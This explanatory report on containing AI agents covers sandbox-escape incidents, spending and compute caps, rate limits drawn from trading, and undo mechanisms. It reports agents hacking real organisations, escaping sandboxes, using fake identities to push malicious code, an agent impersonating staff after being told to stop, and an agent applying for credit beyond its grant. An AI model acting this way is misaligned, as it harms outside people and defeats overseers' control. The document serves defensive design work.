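According to a news report reposted by the office of Rep. Lieu, a US congressman, Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, in which a model under development had hacked an outside system. The model had reached the internet because an independent testing company had misconfigured the environment.

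### Internet access on by design

AISI's case differs because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to find out what the models could do without them.

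In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's approval. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos runs aren't independent evidence of how often the model misbehaves, because some agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically told to deceive. One of Sol's actions exposed a server containing attack material to the public internet. OpenAI says that the set-up did not work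 and that there is no evidence any real system contacted the server.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm, partly because a human reviewer rejected the malicious code. It acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

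The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's internal systems, but AISI also says that no agent tried to break out, so this result is little evidence of how strong the machines were. Because the agents could reach the whole internet, the sandbox did not protect anyone outside AISI. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and now plans to add them to these, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test.

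### Bad configuration or inadequate sandboxes

People disagree about whether these incidents show that organisations set up sandboxes badly or that capable models can defeat good ones. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and contrasts its open connection with the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited. The press was less careful about this difference. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

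Anthropic is right that there was no working barrier to break, but its explanation accounts less convincingly for the harm, because Opus 4.7 kept attacking a system it had recognised as real.

The sandboxes used by Anthropic and Meta were not set up as their designers intended, and neither was the DNS filter in OpenAI's September run. AISI's sandbox was set up as intended, but its designers had chosen to allow internet access.

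OpenAI's July incident is the best candidate for a case where a well-configured sandbox failed. The company says it had tested and validated the sandbox before agents combined several unknown flaws to get past it. That supports the old worry that confinement will fail against a system good enough at finding flaws. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

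But the design also had weaknesses that didn't depend on unknown flaws. Many agents shared one credential, and their first message board didn't rely on a security flaw. METR notes that Artifactory isn't designed to keep different users' activity separate. OpenAI broke Lampson's rule by letting confined programs call a service that was neither confined nor trustworthy enough. It restarted the tests after finding that agents had already taken control of that service once.

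None of these reports describes the failure of a sandbox that was fully disconnected and correctly configured. This is a good reason to disconnect high-risk agents, but weak evidence that disconnection would always contain them. OpenAI's agents found new flaws in real software and took control of machines that hosted their sandboxes. An organisation may also never learn of an escape that its monitoring misses, as Anthropic's three-month delay suggests.

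The incidents may also overstate how often released models would behave this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off or omitted safeguards that normally accompany these models. In later OpenAI experiments, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A shop that uses a released model should therefore expect fewer escape attempts, but it still needs the sandbox in case those safeguards fail. In the September case, the agent was doing a search task, not a cyber test, and the reward already penalised what it did.

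## Capping compute, money and time

An agent that never leaves its sandbox can still work all week and run up a large bill unless a resource ceiling stops it.

A hard stop ends the work as soon as the agent reaches the ceiling. A soft warning alerts the agent or the staff when little is left, but the work continues. A pause halts the agent until a named member of staff either grants more or ends the job. The shop might use all three, with a warning at $400, a pause at $500 and a hard stop at $600 that nobody on duty can change.

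In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. The harness imposed a hard stop on each attempt at $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time, and a tool let the model check how much of each remained. Such a tool helps an agent plan its work, but only the hard stop limits the loss, because the agent may ignore the tool.

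### Enforcing the cap from outside

If a cap exists only in the agent's instructions, nothing enforces it. The agent may lose count, decide that the task deserves more, or obey a planted message that tells it to keep spending. A counter inside the agent's own process is little better if the agent can edit the program or restart it to reset the counter.

The operating system can enforce some caps instead. On Linux, for example, an administrator can limit the memory and the number of running programs for an agent and everything it starts, and can limit storage with disk quotas. The agent can't avoid these limits by launching a helper program, and it can't raise them with ordinary permissions.

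The simplest way to cap an agent's spending is to give it a prepaid account. If a card holds $500 and has no overdraft, the bank refuses any payment that would exceed the balance, even if the agent's figure for the balance is wrong.

It also helps to keep the cap on a different machine from the agent. In OpenAI's July incident, an agent took full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and could have changed any quota there. To change an account balance at a bank or cloud provider, it would have had to break into the bank's or provider's systems as well.

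A meter that records spending only after each request lets agents overspend. If 40 agents can each start a $2 request before the meter updates, the account may go $80 over its limit. The software can avoid this by reserving each request's maximum cost before starting it, much as Chen's ledger does.

The meter also needs the right prices. Adamczewski and Bloom tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI had published its prices, so their harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's turned out to be about twice as high. The hard stop worked as programmed, but attempts that hit the $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. The budget tool was also wrong, showing about $160 when Astra had spent $300. The researchers later excluded a solution that had cost $405, but a model with the correct figure might have paced its work differently. A cap on tokens would not have depended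 on the price.

### Caps inside caps

Suppose the shop assigns 40 agents to move old order records into a new database, and allows each of them $25 a day for calls to a language model. Together they could spend $1,000. If the account that pays for all of them has a cap of $600 a day, the account cap is the one that binds:

daily spending ≤ min(40 × $25, $600) = $600.

The $25 caps still matter because they limit an agent stuck in a loop to wasting about 4% of the $600 account. Without a cap, that agent could spend all of it and stop the other 39. But the caps don't guarantee every agent a share. If 24 agents spend their full allowance first, they use all $600 and the other 16 get nothing. The shop could cut each allowance to $15, but some money would then go unspent whenever some agents had little to do.

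Both caps renew every morning, so they are only daily limits, and the agents could spend $18,000 over a 30-day month. To cap the whole project, the shop needs a limit that doesn't renew, such as a prepaid balance of $5,000.

Reaching a cap can waste the money already spent. Say each agent's work for the day costs $20. If all 40 start together and work at the same pace, the account runs out when each has spent $15, and the shop has paid $600 for 40 jobs that are three-quarters done. If it had started only 30, all of them would have finished for the same money. The software should start a job only if the account can cover it to the end, and should reserve a little money for shutting it down. If the shop reserves an extra $1 per job to save progress and leave the records in order, it can start 28 jobs for $588.

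The order of steps within a job also matters. If an agent copies a batch of records and checks the copy before deleting the original, an abrupt stop leaves some duplicates. If it deletes the batch before writing it to the new database, the same stop can lose the records for good, and the spending meter doesn't count that damage. The mathematics test avoided this problem because the agents worked in containers with no network access. When 66 of Astra's attempts ran out of money without a verified proof, they left no half-changed system behind.

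### What a compute ceiling does to capability

A ceiling on compute stops useful work as well as waste. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems within the official caps, while four other models solved none. Under those caps, one attempt at every problem should cost at most $20,400, or $300 per problem. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of over $220,000.

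| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the cap would have cut all of them off. Repeated attempts also mattered, because two of those problems were solved in only one attempt out of three. Most problems on the list remained unsolved despite the spending and repeated attempts. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems without solving any.

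By 29 October, however, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. A ceiling restricts what one model can do on one account, but not what somebody else can do with a better model or more money.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of budget more directly by giving agents token budgets from small to very large on several sets of tasks. On the cyber tasks, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same absolute amount. For around 8% of these tasks, agents succeeded only with 10 million tokens or more. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

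The researchers also estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens even when an agent works efficiently, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. An agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes a human an hour, and billions on work that takes a week.

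A modest budget can rule out a long, many-stage attack while still allowing short jobs. This protection weakens over time because newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, and as tokens get cheaper, a fixed dollar cap allows more of them. A cap on each attempt also doesn't restrain someone who can try repeatedly, so the total across attempts needs its own limit.

The relationship doesn't hold on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

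Safety tests also have to use the same budget the agent will have in deployment. AISI capped one series of tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, and acknowledges that the cap artificially lowers success rates. If the shop tests an agent at that budget and then deploys it with 50 million tokens, the deployed system may be considerably more capable than the one tested.

### Agents in charge of a business

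The best-known trials of AI agents with limited funds have been in small shops. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, had a Claude model named Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The programmer Willison quotes its financial limit in *Project Vend*: "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0".

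Anthropic attributes the losses to poor judgement in ordinary trading. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discount codes to employees who pressed for them, and gave some items away. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*, a news summary, reports that the shop lost nearly 20% of its value in about a month.

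The bankruptcy rule didn't prevent these mistakes, but other parts of the set-up kept them small. Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, so the agent couldn't use it to run up debts with strangers.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a procedure that made Claudius check costs before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked each purchase. But it remained easy to manipulate, and Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports losses of over $1,000 across offices and newsrooms.

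Andon Labs then gave a larger sum, $100,000, and a corporate credit card to a Claude-based agent called Luna to run a shop in San Francisco, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) describes the limit as an instruction to spend less than $100,000 while turning a profit. If the card allowed more, the limit depended entirely on Luna following that instruction.

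By September, $60,000 of the money was left and revenue was far behind the cost of the agent's tokens, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That balance doesn't account for future rent under Andon Labs' three-year lease, which costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in all, however little Luna spends.

An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, received just over $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that after about a month, less than $5,000 remained and the café had made $5,700 in sales, although much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists poor purchases by Mona, including 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu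 used.

Andon Labs thinks Mona forgot its earlier orders because they had dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. If so, Mona could not have kept a reliable count of its own spending either. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. A cap on purchases alone would not limit that expense.

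There have been only a few of these trials, and Andon Labs, which took part in all of them, expected things to go wrong. So the trials are better evidence of how agents lose money than of how much a typical business would lose.

### Where ceilings fail

A ceiling limits only the resources that its designers thought to count. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Luna, the AI agent running a shop in San Francisco, applied for credit. A loan would have let Luna spend more than its grant and left the company with the debt. Income also raises the limit if the agent can spend it, so the shop should pay that income into an account the agent can't use.

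AI systems can also use compute that their developer doesn't own. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers in July, and the agent that escaped in September sent questions to someone else's chatbot. A quota on OpenAI's own machines would not have counted either use. Anthropic suggests that more capable systems may one day have reason to acquire resources without human oversight, so whether a system is allowed to borrow or open accounts matters as much as the amount of resources it is given.

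Some harmful actions use almost no compute, money or time. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona was told to stop but did it again under another colleague's name. Mona also sent the police a permit sketch that they had to return, and sent suppliers "EMERGENCY" emails. Each message takes a few tokens to write, and most of the burden falls on whoever has to deal with it. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues that a person should check such messages before they go out.

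Agents can also commit a business to future payments. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius and a second agent were ready to agree a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the difference, however large. A staff member pointed out that US law bans such contracts, and the agents dropped the plan. A check on the shop's balance would not have caught the problem, because no money had moved.

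People can also suffer when an agent runs out of money partway through a commitment. If wages had come from Luna's grant, an employee might have worked for two weeks and then found the account empty. Andon Labs avoided this by employing the staff itself and guaranteeing their pay, but the agent's ceiling therefore doesn't limit spending on wages.

Finally, a ceiling doesn't constrain an agent if whoever can raise it always agrees to. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, partly to make Claudius less generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

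Human approvers can slip into the same habit. If staff raise the $600 account cap by 20% whenever the agents run short, four approvals take it to $1,244. The shop can make each increase expire at the end of the day, so the next request starts from $600.

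## Limiting the rate of action

A rate limit slows an agent down, which gives staff a chance to notice a problem and stop the agent. A spending cap alone doesn't control how fast the agent spends the money. The shop's American refund agent could empty a $600 account with thirty $20 refunds in a few seconds, before anybody had looked at the first one.

That time is useful only if monitoring reveals the problem, a person sees the alert and decides to act, and the stop works. Otherwise, the rate limit only delays the same loss. In OpenAI's September incident, a person acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

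### The token bucket

The usual method comes from computer networking. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, describes an imaginary bucket of tokens. Applied to an agent, it works like this:

1. The bucket holds at most b tokens and starts full.
2. Software adds r tokens a minute and discards any that don't fit.
3. When the agent requests an action, the software looks for a token. If it finds one, it removes the token and lets the action through.
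4. If there is no token, the software delays the action, refuses it or marks it for different treatment.

Suppose b is 10 and r is 2. After a quiet spell, the agent can issue ten refunds at once and then one every 30 seconds. If it stops for five minutes, the bucket is full again. Allowing bursts is useful because complaints arrive irregularly, and a strict gap of 30 seconds would delay the refund for the second of two customers who wrote at the same moment.

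The agent can't spend more tokens than the bucket held at the start plus those added since, so in any period of t minutes

number of actions ≤ b + rt.

*Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) sets the same limit for internet traffic and requires it to hold over every time period, so a sender can't evade it by timing what it sends.

If staff need 45 minutes to detect a fault and stop the agent, it can take at most 10 + 2 × 45 = 100 actions, which is one way to get the 100 refunds in the shop's worst-case calculation. With a response time of two and a half hours, the maximum is 310. OpenAI's agents had internet access for eleven days in July before an alert exposed them, and the same limit would allow 31,690 actions in that time. If software could stop the agent within a minute, the maximum would be 12. Ten of those would come from the burst, so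 shrinking the bucket would then reduce the maximum more than responding faster would.

Networks often require one token per byte, so that large packets use up more of the allowance. The shop could likewise require one token per dollar refunded. It could also make every refund draw tokens from two buckets. At one token per refund, the bucket of 10 alone permits 2,890 refunds in a day. Adding a second bucket that holds 40 tokens and gains 10 an hour would reduce that to 280, while still allowing a short burst.

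The shop also has to decide what the software does with refunds over the limit. It can hold them in a queue, but then staff who stop the agent also have to clear the queue, or the bad refunds will still go out. Refusing them is simpler, although the agent may keep trying. The software could also flag them for a person to review.

### Fixed windows and shared limits

A simpler design counts actions in fixed periods and resets the count at the start of each. If the limit is 100 an hour, the agent can take 100 actions at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00, which is twice the limit within two minutes. A token bucket that holds 100 and gains 100 an hour would allow at most 103 in those two minutes. It would still allow 200 in an hour, because the agent can use 100 stored tokens and 100 new ones. To guarantee at most 100 in any hour, the shop could use a bucket that holds 10 and gains 90 an hour, or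 record the time of each action and count those in the last 60 minutes.

Limits on separate agents add up. If each of the shop's 40 branches has a refund agent with its own bucket that holds 10 refunds and refills at 2 a minute, together they can issue 400 refunds at once and 80 a minute after that. In 45 minutes they could issue 4,000, worth $80,000. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* notes that the combined burst matters only when every sender bursts at the same instant. Unrelated senders may rarely do that, but 40 copies of one model could well do so if they share a flaw.

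The company therefore needs a shared bucket that applies to every refund. With the original settings, this would limit the 40 agents to a total of 100 refunds in 45 minutes, but each agent could issue only one every 20 minutes on average. A shared bucket of 40 with a refill of 10 a minute would allow 490 refunds in the same 45 minutes. The company should also keep the separate limits, for the same reason as with nested spending caps.

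### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated trading has the longest field record of limits on fast software. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders, and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

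A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old function, unused since 2003, and the new type of order switched it on. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest the function, so it now sent orders without stopping. On average, Knight made about 89,000 trades and eventually lost about $10 million for each minute.

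Knight had warnings and limits, but none of them were set up to stop its trading. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. These emails weren't meant as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool, but the tool didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

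Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers then developed the same fault.

A simple cap on orders per minute might not have helped much. The software normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so Knight would have had to set the cap very high. The SEC says Knight also lacked a check comparing the orders leaving the software with those entering it. The shop can compare refunds with complaints in the same way. If ten complaints have produced 50 refunds, something is wrong even if the agent is within its rate limit.

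The market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010, already required better controls. Brokers must have systems designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, individually or over a short period, or because they are duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

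Knight broke this rule even though it had reviewed its own compliance. The review mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Yet one of Knight's trading groups already had controls that automatically shut down some of its strategies when losses passed a limit.

### Pausing a stock or a whole market

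Exchanges have their own limits, which apply to everyone who trades. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 9% in 13 minutes and then recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. Trading continued because the market-wide halt then in force required a 10% fall, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, wrote the report at the SEC's request.

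The SEC later approved Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a price band for each stock. Under the original settings in Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, the band for most large companies' shares was 5% above and below a reference price. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid to buy rises to the top, and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The 15-second wait gives a brief error time to correct itself before trading pauses.

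Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* that large, short-lived price swings were less common under this system than before single-stock limits existed. Markets may have changed in other ways between the two periods, so the limits may not explain the whole difference. A badly chosen reference price can also cause needless pauses. Hughes reports in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses fell by more than 75% after a change to the first reference price of the day for stocks that don't trade in the opening auction.

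Market-wide trading halts date from 1988, and their original thresholds were fixed numbers of index points. As the index rose, the same number of points represented a smaller percentage fall. The first halt, in October 1997, came after a fall of only about 4.5%, even though the exchanges had raised the threshold earlier that year. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998. Today, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. Similarly, if a company caps its agents' actions at a fixed number, the cap becomes tighter relative to the business as the business grows.

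The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. Automatic messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, but CME, an exchange for futures based on the same index, had to stop trading by hand after its staff heard about the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. The staff already knew that a halt was likely and were waiting on the call, so a company whose staff have to diagnose an unexpected problem should expect a longer delay.

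### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016 with a threshold of 5%. The halt stopped trading on two of its first four days, and China soon abolished it, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

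One suspected cause is the "magnet effect". Investors can't sell during a halt, so some sell beforehand, which lowers prices and brings the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modelled this process mathematically and compared the model with trading in US index futures from 2013 to 2020. As the model predicts, volatility, trading activity and the likelihood of sharp falls all rose as the market approached the threshold. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the stocks' individual price ceilings became six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

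Other studies did not find a magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading in individual stocks calmed down as prices neared their daily limits, especially when prices were falling. Research by the WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the US halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group saw no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds and had too little data to judge the 20% threshold. It noted that the market kept falling after all four halts and settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds.

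The Working Group's argument is weak on the main question, which is whether fear of a halt speeds up selling before it, because a further fall after the halt is not evidence either way. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time to observe trading as the market neared the threshold. But the evidence on the other side is also flawed, because markets are usually volatile during large falls, and fear of a halt is hard to separate from fear of the news that caused the fall.

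The magnet effect is most plausible when the threshold is so tight that ordinary movements can reach it, as in China. Vereckey quotes one of the model's creators, who recommends setting wider thresholds in more volatile markets and looking for more direct evidence of disorder than the price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another mathematical study, suggests that basing the halt on volatility instead of price would weaken the effect.

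### From trading to AI agents

The Knight case applies most directly to AI agents. A company can put a limit in the path of every action, count the actions of all its agents together, compare their output with the work that came in, and decide beforehand who will disconnect a faulty system. These measures don't require anyone to understand why the software went wrong.

Pausing an AI agent is less useful than halting a market. During a market halt, thousands of traders can gather information, and some may decide that prices have fallen too far and buy. An agent that has misunderstood its task won't necessarily correct itself during a 15-minute pause, so somebody has to find the fault before the agent resumes. An exchange can also stop all its traders at once, whereas an agent may act through many services that no single control can stop.

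The magnet effect may not apply to AI agents. An agent that can see its remaining allowance might hurry to finish before a pause, but the market studies are not evidence of this because they concern investors who fear being unable to sell. A company could test for the effect by showing its agent the remaining allowance in some runs and hiding it in others.

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes the market circuit breaker as a crude limit that needs no model of the system it stops. The breaker therefore provides less assurance than a limit based on how the system behaves, such as a self-driving car's safe stopping distance. Having a person approve every action would provide closer control, but it would slow the system to human speed and remove much of the reason for using it.

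Manheim proposes a compromise in which software monitors for unusual behaviour and people adjust the limits at their own pace. The shop could cut its agent's limit from two refunds a minute to one every ten minutes whenever refunds per complaint double, until a person has reviewed the change. Manheim knew of no such system in 2018, and the idea depends on software recognising unusual behaviour.

Measurements of rate limits as a safety control on AI agents are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of how well language models attack AI systems, recorded how often the models hit rate limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, 46.9%, and hit limits in 16.4% of its attempts. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5 also performed well, though they hit limits in about a third of their attempts. The study didn't compare the same model with and without a limit, so these figures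 don't measure how much the limits reduced the models' success.

The persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues came closer, but the researchers both slowed and shortened the AI's messages, so the effect of speed alone is unknown. *RATION* (2026) uses a model to extract limits from a user's request, including a maximum value for one action and a maximum total number of calls, but these two caps don't limit how fast the system acts.

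### Where rate limits fail

Even a limit of one action a day gives no protection against harm that takes a single action. One email can reveal a customer's address, and one upload was enough to release the malicious package in Anthropic's tests. The shop has to block such actions or have a person check them first.

Harm can also build up slowly. Suppose a fraudster gets the agent to issue one false $20 refund an hour. The agent stays far below its limit of two a minute and never triggers an alert for unusual speed, but the shop loses $175,200 in a year. The bound b + rt keeps growing until someone notices, so the shop also needs a fixed limit on total refunds and regular checks that individual refunds were correct.

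If each account has its own limit, somebody with 40 accounts gets 40 allowances. An agent that can open accounts can likewise raise its total limit by opening more. The shop can put one shared limit on the payment account that all refunds come from, however many customers or agents are involved. An outside website that receives the agents' messages has no equivalent place to set a shared limit, because it may not know that the accounts belong together.

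Finally, a rate limit can delay urgent work. If the shop discovers that a heater it sold can catch fire, it may need to email 5,000 customers. With a burst of 10 and a refill of 2 a minute, the last email would go out more than 41 hours later. A named member of staff could check the message and the list of recipients, then lift the limit for that message alone. The agent shouldn't be able to lift the limit by declaring an emergency, since a fraudster could persuade the agent that one exists.

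Actions that only prevent harm, such as cancelling a refund before it goes out, should not need a token. Some US exchanges make a similar exception. According to the MWCB Working Group, three of Cboe's exchanges continued to accept cancellations for all securities during the trading halt of 18 March 2020, so traders could withdraw orders before the market reopened.

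## Making actions reversible

Stopping an agent prevents further damage but doesn't repair what it has already done. If the shop's refund agent deletes 50 order records before staff disconnect it, the loss depends on whether anyone can restore them. Reversibility lowers the unrecoverable share in the loss formula, but only for actions that someone can undo in practice.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

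- A version history, or a copy made before the action, records the earlier state in full.
- Whoever took the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the agent puts the wrong price on a kettle. A log of old prices meets the first requirement. The second is not met if only the database administrator can change prices back, and the third is not met if a customer has already bought the kettle.

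The study sorts actions into five classes. The examples here come from the shop.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Editing a private draft after saving the old version | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ordering stock that the supplier will take back for a $15 fee | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
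| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Revoking an employee's access to the order system | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act without explicit permission |

A tool the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4. The classes don't measure how much harm an action can do. An irreversible thank-you email is harmless, while a $50,000 stock order can hurt the shop even if the supplier takes most of it back.

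### Restoring, compensating and delaying

If the agent overcharges a customer by $40, the shop can refund the money. Restoration would put everything back as it was, but a refund is compensation, because the customer went without the $40 for a while and may have paid an overdraft fee.

The shop can also delay the effect, for instance by saving an email as a draft until somebody has checked it. Email programs with an "undo send" button similarly hold each message for a few seconds, because the sender can't reliably recall it once it reaches the recipient's mailbox.

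A delay stops every faulty refund only if it lasts longer than staff need to react. Suppose the shop holds each refund for H minutes, and staff need D minutes to detect a fault, stop the agent and cancel the waiting refunds. If D is greater than H, only refunds the agent issues in the first D − H minutes of the fault can be paid. The earlier token bucket, which holds 10 refunds and gains 2 a minute, limits these to 10 + 2(D − H). If D is 150 minutes, a one-hour hold cuts the maximum from 310 refunds to 190, and a three-hour hold cuts it to zero. However, the three-hour hold also delays every honest customer's refund.

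### Undo for agents

Engineers can make changes reversible in several ways. A snapshot copies the whole state before the agent starts. An undo log records the old value at each change. A compensating sequence cancels out the original actions with further ones. A staged transaction keeps the changes provisional until a check is complete.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, proposed an early design that combines some of these. The agent acts first, then a person looks at the result and keeps or undoes it. They argue that people can judge a result more easily than unfamiliar code.

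GoEx offers two kinds of undo, one of which is versioning. A database keeps the change in an open transaction, which it can still cancel, until the user accepts the change. For files, the version-control program Git keeps the earlier copy. Versioning restores the old state dependably, but other database users may have to wait for the transaction to end.

With reversal, the change takes effect at once and a language model writes a second command to undo it. Other people can keep working, but the undo command may be wrong. GoEx therefore first tries both commands on a small imitation of the database. The model also writes that imitation, so the test may contain the same mistake as the command. Patil and colleagues describe the design but do not measure how often its undo works.

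An undo command may also need information that the action destroys. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The new state doesn't contain the original value, so the software can restore it only if it saved that value beforehand.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model to write 600 changes meant to improve an agent's own software, each with a way to undo it. Of these, 197 improved the software but failed the undo test, and standard repair methods, such as giving the model feedback and letting it try again, fixed none of them. The main obstacle was that the model's undo commands covered settings and tools but not files or the order of processing steps. A program with privileged access to the test states found a working undo for only 48 of the 197 with those commands, but for 191 with a larger set. With the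 larger set, the model fixed 142 of the 143 cases that required it. The experiment covered only a simulated agent environment, so it doesn't show how to undo effects on other people.

STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, can undo a whole sequence of steps. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), STRATUS saves a checkpoint before a repair, lists the actions it takes and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep the result. If the repair fails, an undo agent reverses the actions, starting with the latest. For example, if a repair created a server and then moved traffic to it, the undo agent has to move the traffic back before it deletes the server.

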